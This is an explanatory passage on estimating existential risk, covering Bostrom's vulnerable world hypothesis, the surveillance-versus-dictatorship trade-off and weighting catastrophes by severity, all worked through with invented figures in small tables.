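Some measures reduce one risk and increase another. For example, asteroid deflection technology could save humanity from an impact, but Ord and others worry that somebody could use it to send an asteroid towards the Earth.

Surveillance involves a much larger trade-off. In his "vulnerable world hypothesis", Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. So far, all the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, such as an easy way for anyone to create a deadly virus. If the urn contains a black ball, humanity will eventually draw it unless it stops inventing things.

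The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four possible ways to protect a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, make sure there is no large and varied population of people who might misuse technology, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. *The vulnerable world hypothesis* concludes that this gives people a reason to support stronger surveillance and preventive policing, though other considerations could outweigh it.

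One such consideration is that a future dictator could use the same system, as Caplan's argument about world government suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that worldwide surveillance would reduce the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic from 3% to 1%. There is already a 1% risk of permanent dictatorship. Surveillance adds a 5% chance that somebody captures the system, and each capture has a 30% chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship that would not otherwise have happened. That adds 5% × 30%, or 1.5 points. If the two outcomes exclude each other:

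| | Without surveillance | With surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from an engineered pandemic | 3% | 1% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 1% | 2.5% |
| Total | 4% | 3.5% |

The total falls by half a point, whereas someone who studied only pandemics would report a fall of two points. If the chance of capture were 7% instead of 5%, surveillance would add 2.1 points to the risk of dictatorship and the total would rise. The decision therefore depends on an estimate that would be very hard to make accurately. It might be better to look for a more limited design, such as a system that monitors DNA orders but not private conversations. If that reduced the pandemic risk by one point and added 0.1 points to the risk of dictatorship, the total would fall by 0.9 points.

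Manheim's hypothesis also affects the case for surveillance. Preventive policing might stop a terrorist from releasing a virus, but it would not make supply chains less fragile. Spending on surveillance could therefore leave humanity exposed to a different kind of collapse, even if nobody misused the system.

### Weighting outcomes by how bad they are

All these calculations treat every existential catastrophe as equally bad. The EA Forum entry on total existential risk defends this as a reasonable approximation in most cases. A permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but that difference is small compared with how far both fall short of what humanity could have achieved.

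One of the entry's two exceptions is a "hellish" catastrophe, which creates enormous suffering as well as destroying humanity's potential. An estimator can allow for this by multiplying each outcome's probability by its badness. The outcomes must be mutually exclusive, and the estimator has to choose a unit, such as the badness of extinction. The probabilities and badness weights below are invented.

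| Outcome | Probability | Badness (extinction = 1) | Probability × badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 6% | 1 | 0.06 |
| Comfortable life under permanent AI control | 4% | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| Permanent dictatorship with extreme suffering | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 |
| Total | 10.5% | | 0.126 |

The dictatorship accounts for about 5% of the total risk but 40% of the expected harm. Someone who looked only at probabilities would prioritize preventing comfortable AI control, which is eight times as likely as the dictatorship but causes less than a third as much expected harm.

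The weights depend on moral views as well as facts. Someone who cares mainly about future generations might consider extinction nearly the worst possible outcome because it prevents so many lives, while someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might give a quick extinction a much lower weight. The estimator should keep the probabilities and the weights in separate columns so readers can replace the weights with their own.

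Weighting the risks by severity can also reverse the decision about surveillance. Surveillance lowers the risk of extinction by 2 points but raises the risk of permanent dictatorship by 1.5 points, so it does more harm than good if permanent dictatorship is more than a third worse than extinction.

The entry's other exception, which it credits to Ord, is a risk that is more likely in worlds with high potential. AI may cause a catastrophe, but it may also help humanity achieve far more. Suppose that without advanced AI, humanity has a 5% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 1 unit if it survives. With advanced AI, the risk is 15% but the future is worth 2 units. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected value is 0.95 units without AI and 1.7 with it. Someone who tried only to minimise total risk would reject AI permanently and give up almost half of the 1.7 units.

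This is not an argument for building AI quickly. If waiting 20 years reduced the risk from 15% to 8% and still led to the better future, the expected value would rise to 1.84, minus whatever humanity lost by waiting.
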